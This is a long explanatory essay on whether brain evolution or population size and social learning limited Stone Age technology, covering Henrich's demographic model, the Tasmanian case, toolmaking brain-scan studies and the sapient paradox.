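Brains then shrank, and those of living people are on average about 11 percent smaller than those of ice age *Homo sapiens*, yet technology changed faster than ever. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, which they link to language, needs less brain tissue than older, intuitive thought. That explanation is speculative, but the shrinkage is the closest available test of whether technology regresses when brains get smaller, and it did not.

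*Homo floresiensis* had lost far more brain volume, or had never had it. This species lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a meter tall and had a brain of about 430 ml. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* still credits it with sophisticated tools. The brain volume comes from a single skull, and small bodies usually have small brains. If its ancestors had larger brains, the species may also have inherited methods that it could not have invented. It is still good evidence that a hominin could make stone tools with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. *Homo naledi*, a South African species of about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 500 ml, but Key reports that archaeologists have not linked any tools to it, so it does not add to this evidence.

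### Tools, diet and the cost of a brain

A brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A hominin with a larger brain therefore had to eat more or better food, or save energy elsewhere. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, under which a richer diet allowed hominins to manage with a smaller gut, and because the gut also uses a lot of energy, this freed energy for the brain. The dates fit, since the gut shrank about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, as *Homo erectus* appeared with its larger brain.

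The trade-off between brain and gut size may not be a general rule. In 2011, Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 mammal species and found no tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts. Large brains would still have needed a reliable supply of energy.

Key adds tools to the hypothesis, which turns it into a loop:

1. Stone tools give hominins access to richer food and reduce the chewing it needs.
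2. The richer diet supplies energy for a larger brain.
3. A larger brain makes more complex foraging and toolmaking possible.
4. The new tools and methods improve the diet again.

This is an example of gene-culture coevolution, in which traditions affect which genes spread and genes affect which traditions people can practice. In the best-known case, a recent one, populations that kept herds evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. The evidence for the Stone Age is less direct. Key cites a finding that Middle Pleistocene humans had larger brains in steppe and grassland, which may reflect the demands and rewards of hunting large grazing animals.

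A loop like this makes it hard to tell which came first. Suppose brains and tools each have a score, and in every period each gains 10 percent of the other's score. If brains start at 1 and tools at 0, after 20 periods brains are at 3.42 and tools at 3.30. Swapping the starting scores swaps the results. Working out which came first from the final scores would require measuring both to within about 4 percent. The largest skull of Asian *Homo erectus* is 57 percent larger than the smallest, and the dates of many fossils and tools are uncertain by tens of thousands of years.

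The first toolmakers did not need large brains, since flakes appeared more than a million years before brains reached 800 ml. But that delay is a problem for the loop, because if better food soon led to bigger brains and bigger brains to better tools, a million years of flaking should have had more effect. Some link must have been weak. It may have been diet, since researchers still disagree about whether hominins came to rely more on meat.

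### Neurons, brain shape and language

Two brains of the same size can differ in how many neurons they hold, how those neurons connect and how large each region is. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009, they reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. This is close to the number they expected for a primate brain of that size, so they describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain.

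On this view, humans needed only more of the usual neural tissue, not a new kind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of hominin brains, but about how quickly AI might improve. A brain with an ordinary number of neurons for its size can still be much larger than expected for a primate of the same body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds that hominin brains grew relative to body mass, and at an accelerating rate. Neuron counts also don't show how neurons connect, and no one can count neurons in a fossil.

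Neither the ratio of brain size to body size nor absolute brain size consistently predicts cognitive ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the ratio fails to predict how capuchin monkeys compare with gorillas. Absolute size has exceptions too, since elephants and whales have much larger brains than people.

Fossils preserve some evidence of how the brain was organized because it leaves an impression on the inside of the skull. According to Key, the frontal lobes took on a more human form only after 1.7 million years ago, slightly later than the first handaxes, and features like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene. In 2018, Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found that the rounded shape of the modern brain reached its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after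 brains had reached their present size. Impressions on bone do not show how a rounder brain works differently, and specialists often disagree about what the folds on the brain's surface mean.

Language is the change in brain organization that would matter most for technology, and its date is the least certain. *Shared Brain Lateralization Patterns in Language and Acheulean Stone Tool Production* (Uomini and Meyer, 2013) lists published estimates from 1.89 million to 50,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues favor about 100,000 years ago, in a species whose brain had already been ready for language for more than 100,000 years. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) proposes that people in the Middle Pleistocene taught one another with gestures and that language came with modern humans. Key considers dates as early as the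 first handaxes, because people today learn knapping better when a teacher can talk to them.

These estimates rest heavily on the tools themselves. If researchers date language from a handaxe that seems too hard to learn without it, they cannot then use that date as evidence that language produced the handaxe. Anatomy is little help in dating language independently. *No Country for Oldowan Men* quotes a review that found little or no reliable fossil evidence about speech in archaic humans.

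### Scanning people who learn to make stone tools

Another approach is to teach people to make ancient tools and scan their brains. In *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015) trained six archaeology students for two years and scanned them at the start, middle and end. During the scans, the students watched videos of partly worked stones. A red dot marked where the next blow would land, and a white patch marked the flake it was supposed to remove. The students judged either whether the blow would remove that flake or whether it was a good move for making the intended tool.

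The students got better at judging strategy but not at predicting flakes. Those who made thinner handaxes also did better on the questions about handaxes, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation for simple flaking was 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Judging strategy well was weakly associated with higher activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people hold information in mind and work with it.

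Stout and colleagues take this as evidence that handaxes demand more deliberate control than flakes do. The difference between the two correlations is weak evidence, because each rests on about a dozen observations and chance could easily produce a gap that large. The training results are more striking, because the students' flakes became three times as large while their handaxes were no thinner for their width after two years (the ratio went from 2.23 to 2.25). No student reached basic competence in the Levallois method.

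*Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* (Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study with a control group. Seventeen people received about 80 hours of training in making handaxes like those from Boxgrove, and 16 received none. The team again scanned participants' brains at three points, this time tracking how water moves along the nerve fibers. By the last scan, 13 people remained in each group.

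People with more than ten years' experience of crafts such as carpentry made better handaxes at the first attempt. They also had higher readings in a left-side brain pathway that links the frontal and temporal lobes. During training, a right-side pathway between the frontal and parietal lobes changed in the toolmakers relative to the controls, and it changed more in those with craft experience. The standard analysis had found no change across the group, so this result depends on a second method, which the team chose because it could detect smaller differences. Readings also fell among the controls, which widened the gap.

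Hecht and colleagues suggest that learning one skill can change the brain in ways that make the next skill easier to learn. That would add a faster form of feedback between brains and tools, because it works within a lifetime and needs no genetic change. It also makes brain organization harder to treat as a separate cause, since some of it results from practice.

Other studies look for a link with language. Uomini and Meyer measured blood flow to the two sides of the brain and found similar patterns when people made handaxes and when they thought of words. *Teaching to make stone tools* reports that studies of Broca's area, a region involved in speech, have given opposite results. Even a clear overlap would not show whether toolmaking or language came first. The volunteers all had modern brains and had used language since childhood, so their scans can show which abilities people use to make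 a handaxe today, but not which ones *Homo erectus* lacked.

### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

If human brains are simply more powerful than ape brains, people should do better at every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each completed 16 kinds of physical and social task over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone else intended or was looking at (theory of mind).

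| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that skills for learning from and communicating with others set humans apart early in life and later give children access to everything their group knows. In a follow-up with chimpanzees and bonobos, Wobber et al. (2014) found that children were ahead in social skills at age two and further ahead at four.

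The averages obscure differences between tasks. About two-thirds of the social gap comes from the social-learning scale, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. In the physical tests, 74 percent of chimpanzees but only 23 percent of children used a stick to reach a reward, while children were better at using a noise to locate a hidden reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human specialty may be understanding hidden causes in general, including what other people are thinking.

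The apes and children were also tested under different conditions. Some apes, but no children, worked behind a mesh panel. The children had a parent in the room, and a human gave every demonstration. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that studies of this kind confuse differences between species with differences in setting, preparation and age. Herrmann and colleagues reply that shy and bold apes did equally well on the social tasks, and that in earlier studies it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape. Neither point rules out the possibility that the children had an advantage from spending two years learning from people.

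The battery may also be too coarse to detect what a large brain adds. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored similarly to the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either brain size makes little difference to these skills, or the tasks miss the skills it improves. The social gap is harder to attribute to coarse tests, because the tasks detected it.

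### Whether better organization fits the record

Brain organization fits comparisons between children and apes better than brain size does, because children differ from apes most clearly in their ability to learn from others, which cumulative culture requires. But this can explain only differences between species, not why some human societies advanced faster than others when their members had the same kind of brain.

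Timing can hardly rule out brain organization as the cause of an acceleration, because the possible dates for changes in organization are so spread out that one will fall near any acceleration in the record. The frontal lobes changed after 1.7 million years ago, the rounded shape was complete by about 35,000 years ago, and language could have arisen at almost any time in between. Herrmann and colleagues make a narrower claim, that the special social skills developed after *Homo erectus*. Part of their evidence is independent of tools. The brain of *Homo erectus* grew quickly in early life, as a chimpanzee's does, whereas a modern child's develops more slowly.

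Stagnation is a more serious problem for the idea that brains set the pace. People with brains of modern size and shape lived for at least 25,000 years before anyone farmed, and another 10,000 years passed before Newcomen built a steam engine. Better-organized brains may have been necessary for both, but something else determined when farming and the engine appeared.

No one can remove the modern form of the brain from a population to see how its technology changes, but we can more easily imagine leaving the brain intact and removing what people learn from others. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the cognitive skills that set humans apart, so a modern brain would achieve little by itself.

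## How learning from others and population size can hold back or release technology

Even people with modern brains depend on what others teach them, so the number of people they can learn from may limit technology. That number can change much faster than brains do.

Learners make mistakes when they copy a technique, which lowers the general level of skill. A few of them, through luck or experiment, do better than the person they copied, and if others then copy them, the level rises. Knowledge builds up only while these gains exceed the losses. A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on what came before, so many archaeologists have used population size to explain stagnation, advances and lost technologies. Others think the evidence for this is poor, particularly for hunter-gatherers, which everyone was until about 10,000 years ago.

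### How a group can lose a skill by copying it

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) expresses the balance as an equation. Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, each with a skill score. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the best netmaker. Most fall short, and the most common score is below the best netmaker's by an amount *a*. Scores also vary, with a spread of *b*, so a few learners surpass the person they copied.

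Henrich assumes that scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. The equation then takes four steps:

1. The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577b above its peak. If the peak is at m, average skill is m + 0.577b.
2. The best of N people has an expected score of m + b(0.577 + ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The best netmaker is therefore b × ln N above the average.
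3. The learners' scores peak at a below the best netmaker's, so their average is a − 0.577b below it.
4. Average skill gains b × ln N because everyone copies the best person, and loses a − 0.577b through imperfect copying.

Putting the gain and the loss together gives

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

With a = 7, b = 1 and 1,000 netmakers, the best netmaker is 6.9 points above average. Copying loses 6.4 points, so average skill rises by about half a point per generation. With 100 netmakers, the best is only 4.6 points above average and copying still loses 6.4 points, so average skill falls.

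Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners, N* = e^(a/b − 0.577). The ratio a/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of b.

| Difficulty (a/b) | Critical number of learners | Change with 100 learners | With 800 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +0.18 | +2.26 | +4.09 |
| 7 | 616 | −1.82 | +0.26 | +2.09 |
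| 9 | about 4,550 | −3.82 | −1.74 | +0.09 |

A group that shrinks from 5,000 learners to 800 keeps improving at its easier skills but starts to lose its hardest one, even if no one becomes less intelligent. Individuals may occasionally reinvent the lost technique, but it disappears again because too few people can copy it well.

Variation among learners helps technology improve, because when learners make many different mistakes, some of those mistakes will be improvements. If everyone makes the same mistake, b is small and no one does better than the teacher.

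Because the equation uses the logarithm of N, each extra person adds less than the last. Each increase of 1 in difficulty (a/b) requires about 2.7 times as many learners. A skill with a/b = 14, twice as hard as one that 616 people can sustain, would need about 675,000. Population could therefore have limited technology when groups were small, but on this model a modest rise in population would bring only small advances.

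The result also depends on the long tail of the Gumbel distribution. Cutting a group from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the expected best score by 1.8 standard deviations under a Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.7 under a normal distribution. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) found that a shrinking group can still lose skills when skill levels are normally distributed, though the risk is somewhat lower.

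If a and b stayed fixed, skill would fall forever in a population below the threshold. Henrich avoids this by assuming that people settle for tools that are easier to copy, which stops the decline.

### What Tasmania lost

Rising seas cut Tasmanians off from their neighbors for 10,000 years, which no researcher could do as an experiment. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea flooded the land bridge, and the strait eventually grew to about 200 kilometers wide. About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children and older people and assumes that men and women practiced different crafts, which leaves about 800 learners for each craft.

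The archaeological record shows changes after the separation. Rocky Cape had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and none by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island at about the same time. At European contact, Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins, while people in southern Australia had fitted possum-skin cloaks. Stone tools, however, became smaller and finer. A shrinking group could produce this mixture of losses and improvements, as the table shows.

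Henrich rejects climate as an explanation because the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on similar foods in an even colder place, had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. The Fuegians outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Other archaeologists dispute both the losses and the explanation. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and ground the end to a point. Tasmanians went on making bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. In Henrich's model, the hardest skills should be lost first, so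 a group that could still make canoes should have been able to make bone points.

The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals rather than from fishing. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He also argues that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished. But people sometimes ignore fish for other reasons. Britain's first farmers, for example, ate no seafood even when they lived by the sea, and their population was growing.

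Henrich's claim that mainland Australians had hundreds more tools than the Tasmanians' 24 or so does not stand up. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, traced it to a rough guess that combined several mainland tribes. They compared the tools that five Aboriginal peoples used to get food, for which researchers had collected data systematically:

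| People | Tools | Parts in all tools | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. That is true of the number of tools, but the Pitapita's tools had three times as many parts each as the Tasmanians'. The Tiwi, who matched the Tasmanians, also lived on islands and had little contact with the mainland, so Henrich counts them as a second case in his favor. But the people of Groote Eylandt, which is also an island, had tools nearly as complex as those of the Arrernte in the desert.

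Tasmanian tools were simple by the time Europeans arrived, but there is much less evidence that they had once been far more complex. The bone points are the best-documented loss, but also the one Henrich's model explains worst. They disappeared at least 6,500 years after the strait flooded. People may have stopped needing them, perhaps because they no longer made fitted clothing.

Like Tasmania, the Torres and Banks Islands in the Pacific are possible cases of lost technology. In 1912, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described how Torres Islanders, who must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, later had only flimsy bamboo rafts. People on the neighboring Banks Islands forgot how to build canoes and slowly began to relearn it. Henrich admits that the evidence is too thin to favor any particular model. But if islanders did forget how to build canoes, they would also have lost contact with anyone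 who could have taught them again.

### Whether larger populations have more complex tools

If population limits technology, technology should advance when populations grow. In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas tested this for the art, ornaments, musical instruments and improved weapons that archaeologists associate with modern human behavior. Their version of the model has many small groups that people migrate between. Learners first copy a parent and later copy someone more skilled if they can. In simulations, more migration had the same effect as a larger population.

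The three then used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had when these behaviors became established there. According to Collard and colleagues, the dates matched the archaeology in sub-Saharan Africa, North Africa and the Levant, but not in southern, northern or central Asia. The behaviors also vanished from sub-Saharan Africa between 75,000 and 40,000 years ago without density falling below the threshold.

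A later study of whole genomes found different mismatches between population size and the appearance of the behaviors. It estimated that African populations were shrinking when the behaviors first appeared there, 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, and that Europe's population was unusually small when the behaviors arrived. The two sets of genetic estimates disagree too much for either to be a good basis for a test of timing.

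Comparing recent societies avoids the dating problem. Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation:

| What the study compared | Was larger population linked to more complex technology? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing tools of 10 farming groups in Oceania | Yes | – |
| Toolkits of 40 farming and herding groups | Yes | – |
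| Toolkits of 20 hunter-gatherer groups | No | Risk of food running out |
| The same 20 groups, reanalyzed | No | Risk and mobility |
| Toolkits of 49 hunter-gatherer groups | Not after allowing for risk and mobility | Risk |
| Technology of 85 hunter-gatherer groups in western North America | No | Environmental risk |
| Types of stone point in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | No | Global temperature |
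| Fishing in central California, about 950 to 700 years ago | Unlikely | Changing payoffs |

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 study of Oceania found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tool, and that their tools had more parts, even after allowing for risk and for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each group. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found much the same in 40 farming and herding groups, so even critics of the population hypothesis have published evidence for it.

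Risk might matter because people for whom missing a meal is dangerous make specialized tools, which tend to have more parts. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) suggests that this could also apply to the deep past, since the climate began swinging more sharply between warm and cold about 800,000 years ago.

The Californian study tried to determine whether people changed how they fished because they had lost skill or because economic conditions had changed. They switched from nets to hooks and lines, which caught less food per hour, while population density was falling. They quickly adopted a new kind of hook, whereas a gradual loss of skill should have led to a slow return to some older method. This suggests that fishing alone had become more worthwhile than working a net together.

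Two of the six negative results come from the same 20 groups, so the six are not fully independent. With only 20 groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant in a simple test. The threshold falls to about 0.21 for 85 groups, so the study with that larger sample is harder to dismiss.

A more basic objection is that these studies counted the wrong population. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues to Vaesen and colleagues, argues that the relevant population is everyone who shares techniques, which can be much larger than one group. Hunter-gatherer groups in western North America had many contacts with their neighbors, so a census of each group is a poor measure of how many people its members could learn from.

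Collard and colleagues respond that most of the population figures for hunter-gatherers and farmers came from the same kinds of source, yet population size still showed an effect among farmers. They add that hunter-gatherer toolkits are more complex in poorer environments, where populations are usually smaller, so better population counts would be unlikely to reveal a link between population size and toolkit complexity. Neither point establishes how many people exchanged techniques. But unless researchers measure contact between groups in advance, the objection can be used to dismiss any result that contradicts the hypothesis.

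Specialization could also explain the positive results. Larger farming societies often have specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can spend more time practicing a difficult craft. This could make technology more complex even as Henrich's N falls because fewer people practice each craft. Neither study of food producers accounted for specialization.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

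In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After seeing demonstrations, players could make a simple tool that earned little or a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the complex method for good and fall back on the simple one.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran two experiments, published in 2014, in which each learner could observe either one person or five from the previous laboratory "generation":

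- In the first experiment, beginners learned to use image-editing software. Over ten generations, those who could observe five people got steadily better, while those who saw only one did not.
- In the second, trained experts began by tying knots. Later generations lost the skill faster when each learner could observe only one person.

These results support two parts of Henrich's argument, that having more people to learn from can help a group build up a skill and can slow its loss. In Henrich's equation, going from one person to five adds 1.6b per generation, about as much as going from 1,000 to 5,000. The groups in the experiments were too small to show whether that pattern continues at the larger sizes.

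Having more people to learn from does not always improve technology. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had participants make paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Planes flew farther over the generations only when participants saw one person's work. Those who saw the work of two or four people had access to better planes, but their own did not improve. The gains from seeing one person's work were also no greater than those of people who practiced alone.

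An exploratory analysis suggests that participants copied the best plane less well because several planes were too much to remember. Henrich's model assumes that everyone can identify the best person and focus on copying them, which may be harder when there are more people to compare. But Fay's result may apply only to tasks like this one, where people can also learn a lot by trial and error.

Who can observe whom can matter as much as population size. In 2016, Derex and Boyd compared fully connected groups with partly connected groups of the same size. Players in the fully connected groups soon copied the same successful person and stopped exploring alternatives. The partly connected groups kept more varied solutions and later combined them into complex ones that the fully connected groups never found.

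*Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models a similar process mathematically. Separate populations develop different sets of techniques, and migrants bring these together, making new combinations possible. If a new technique lets the land support more people, the larger population can sustain more techniques. Temporary isolation can therefore help, but only if the groups eventually meet.

### The dispute over how people learn

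Vaesen and colleagues object that Henrich's result depends on people copying the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size made no consistent difference when learners copied only a parent or whatever most people did. When learners copied someone at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Several studies of small-scale societies report that people learn most of their skills from their parents.

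Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from others who are noticeably more skilled. When researchers asked the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who had taught them, most named a parent. But boys and young men also learned from great elephant hunters, and the Aka had recently taken up the crossbow, which its first users cannot have learned from their parents. A study in the Congo Basin measured what people believed instead of asking where they had learned it, and found that adults' food taboos had shifted away from their parents' and toward those of other people they knew.

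This is good evidence that people learn from others besides their parents, but weaker evidence that they choose the most skilled people to learn from, since some of the studies do not record why learners chose a particular person.

Henrich's original paper had already considered a mixture of the two kinds of learning. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

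change in average skill = p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

If some children copy their parents instead of the expert, progress and loss are both slower, but the critical number stays the same as long as children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If copying a parent is as imperfect as copying an expert, the critical number rises, but not by much. Only the number of learners who copy the expert has to pass the threshold, so if half of them do, 1,232 people would be enough for a skill with a/b = 7. Population size would therefore stop mattering only if almost all teaching were done by parents.

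The two sides also disagree about what happens when skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of a village that catches 100 fish a day with nets and then, after losing its best netmakers, catches 90. The villagers might practice more, trade for food or accept a smaller catch, but nothing forces them to give up nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that some losses are all or nothing, because someone who forgets how to make a bowstring has a useless bow. Which side is right probably depends on the tool.

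A large population can also be less of an advantage when the parts of a technique depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* models a technique as a string of parts, where changing one part can alter the value of others. Its simulations compared populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger populations did better when parts were few and mostly independent. With more parts, more interaction or more copying errors, their top performers were still better, but they no longer improved more reliably than the smaller populations. If a technique has 50 parts and each has a 1 percent chance of being copied wrongly, learners make at least one mistake 39.5 percent of the time, and a single mistake can spoil the rest of a tightly connected technique.

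Henrich and colleagues point out that the simulations include error rates as high as 50 percent, at which learners get 25 of the 50 parts wrong and do no better than if they had started at random. The criticism is fair for the extreme cases, but the population effect also weakened at lower error rates when parts interacted strongly.

### Limits besides the number of people

Some skills can be learned only by people who already have other skills. *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information* (Madsen and Lipo, 2014) simulates how such skills spread. When a learner lacks a prerequisite, a more skilled person may teach it. More frequent teaching gave the group a richer store of knowledge, provided that people also invented things for themselves. Madsen and Lipo suspect that in the real world, population size matters less than teaching and other factors. If so,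 a large group could stagnate because its experts demonstrate advanced methods without teaching the basics.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, leave population out and ask why technology sometimes keeps growing without settling down. Their model represents a society with two strings of zeros and ones, one for its technologies and one for its needs, problems and goals. The resources it has in each generation are

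resources = S × E − T × (1 − E)

where S is the length of the needs string, T is the length of the technology string and E is how well they match, from 0 to 1. If both strings have 10 digits and the match is 0.8, the society has 8 − 2 = 6 units of resources. Each unit pays for one attempt to add, remove or change a digit in either string. At the same match, strings of 100 digits would pay for 60 attempts, so growth can feed on itself. If the match falls to 0.5, a society with strings of equal length has nothing left to spend.

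Winters and Charbonneau varied how often simulated societies accepted a change at random and how often they accepted one only because it improved the match between technologies and needs. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. About 98 percent of all runs ended when the society used up its resources. With too much randomness, technologies matched needs less and less well. With almost none, most of the surviving societies settled into a few simple needs that their simple technologies already met. Sustained growth required mostly useful changes and enough random ones to create new problems to solve.

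The model's societies that settled down formalize the idea that early toolmakers had no reason to change tools that already worked, but the model does not test whether this happened. The 98 percent figure depends on the settings the researchers chose, many of which had little chance of success. Growth can continue without limit in the model partly because its formula allows resources to rise with every new need.

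*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (Fajardo, Riris and colleagues, 2026) looks for a population threshold in Colombia's archaeological record. The researchers expected new technologies to appear only at long intervals before the population passed the threshold, and close together after it as long as conditions were stable. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of human activity, and estimate that activity began to grow about 13 times faster around 3,575 years ago, with a likely range of 8 to 22 times.

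| Technology in Colombia | Earliest date, years ago |
|---|---|
| Plant management | 11,702 |
| Pottery | 6,769 |
| Goldworking | 3,539 |
| Raised fields for farming | 3,260 |

The dates fit that pattern. The amount of activity varied with changes in El Niño, which affects the region's rainfall, but Fajardo and colleagues found no sign that climatic stress triggered the inventions.

Four technologies are too few to establish a threshold, though. Goldworking may have spread from the Andes farther south, where people were making gold beads by about 3,900 years ago, and the oldest Colombian gold piece has only an estimated place of origin. The statistical model detects a change in how fast activity grew but doesn't measure how many people were exchanging ideas, so it cannot show whether that number had reached a critical size. The same pattern would need to appear in other regions before it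 could count as strong evidence.

### Who counts as part of the population

The N in Henrich's equation is the number of people who can learn from one another, so it can rise even when the population doesn't. Twenty isolated bands with 40 learners each can sustain skills up to a difficulty of about a/b = 4.3. If the bands exchange techniques freely, they have 800 learners in total and can sustain skills up to about 7.3. The gains from free exchange might be smaller than this, because the equation doesn't account for the loss of variety that Derex and Boyd observed when everyone copied the same person.

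Even a large population can have a small N if people live too far apart, avoid strangers, keep their methods secret, or see finished tools without ever watching anyone make them. Henrich suggests that differences in group size and contact, rather than in intelligence, might explain why Neanderthal tools differed from those of *Homo sapiens*.

Archaeologists can estimate how many people lived in a region, though often badly. To test this explanation, they also need to know how far techniques traveled, based on evidence other than the complexity of the tools. Otherwise they could explain any simple toolkit by assuming that its makers had little contact with others.

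## The last hundred thousand years, from early ornaments to farming

By about 70,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa were piercing seashells to make beads and engraving patterns on ochre, a soft red rock. Nearly 60,000 more years passed before anyone farmed. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew calls this delay the sapient paradox. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he asks "what took so long?" if the genetic basis of our species is so old.

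The puzzle depends on people having changed little since they left Africa, as Renfrew (2006) argues in *Becoming Human*. Groups left about 60,000 years ago, spread out and lost contact with one another. Their descendants on every continent share the capacity for language, so the people who left must have had it already. The genetic differences that have arisen since then are small, and Renfrew concludes that a child born today has much the same innate abilities as one born 60,000 years ago. If so, culture produced everything from villages to writing.

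*The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* reports that gene variants linked to brain volume and intelligence tend to be younger than variants linked to other traits, and that one peak of new variants falls between about 300,000 and 2,000 years ago. Some of these variants could have spread after people left Africa. But for genes to explain farming, similar changes would have had to become common in Asia, Africa and the Americas within a few thousand years of each other, among people who no longer met.

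*The sapient paradox*, a 2009 review by the psychologist Merlin Donald, suggests two possible explanations for the apparent delay before farming. The ice age climate may have ruled out farming until about 12,000 years ago. Or there may have been no real delay, because people were inventing boats, painting and navigation all along.

### Whether modern behavior arrived suddenly

Archaeologists once thought that modern human behavior began suddenly in Europe about 45,000 years ago. They use the term "behavioral modernity" for a group of habits, such as art, ornaments, specialized hunting and long-distance trade, that they took as signs of a modern mind. In Europe, many of these habits seemed to appear together as *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, the archaeologist Richard Klein also favors a sudden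 change, but places it in Africa 50,000 to 40,000 years ago and attributes it to a genetic mutation that affected the brain.

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, found many of the same behaviors in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, including blades, very small stone tools, bone tools, specialized hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigment and art. Because these appear at sites far apart in space and time, McBrearty and Brooks infer that people developed them gradually in Africa and later carried them elsewhere. They trace the start of this process to the Middle Stone Age, an African period of prepared cores and stone points that began 300,000 to 250,000 years ago.

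The dispute is partly about how much evidence is enough. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes a stricter view that claims for art before 50,000 years ago need fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from sealed layers. This standard guards against mistaking a few odd scratches for art, but it also makes a behavior appear to start later wherever archaeologists have dug less, including much of Africa.

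Few specialists still defend a sudden revolution, but the record doesn't show steady progress either. *Expanding the causal menu* describes innovations that appear in a region, last for a time, disappear and later return, presumably because people reinvented them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks a genetic improvement in the mind would have left more stable traces. It is hard to see how a population could gain a mental ability, lose it and gain it again within 200,000 years.

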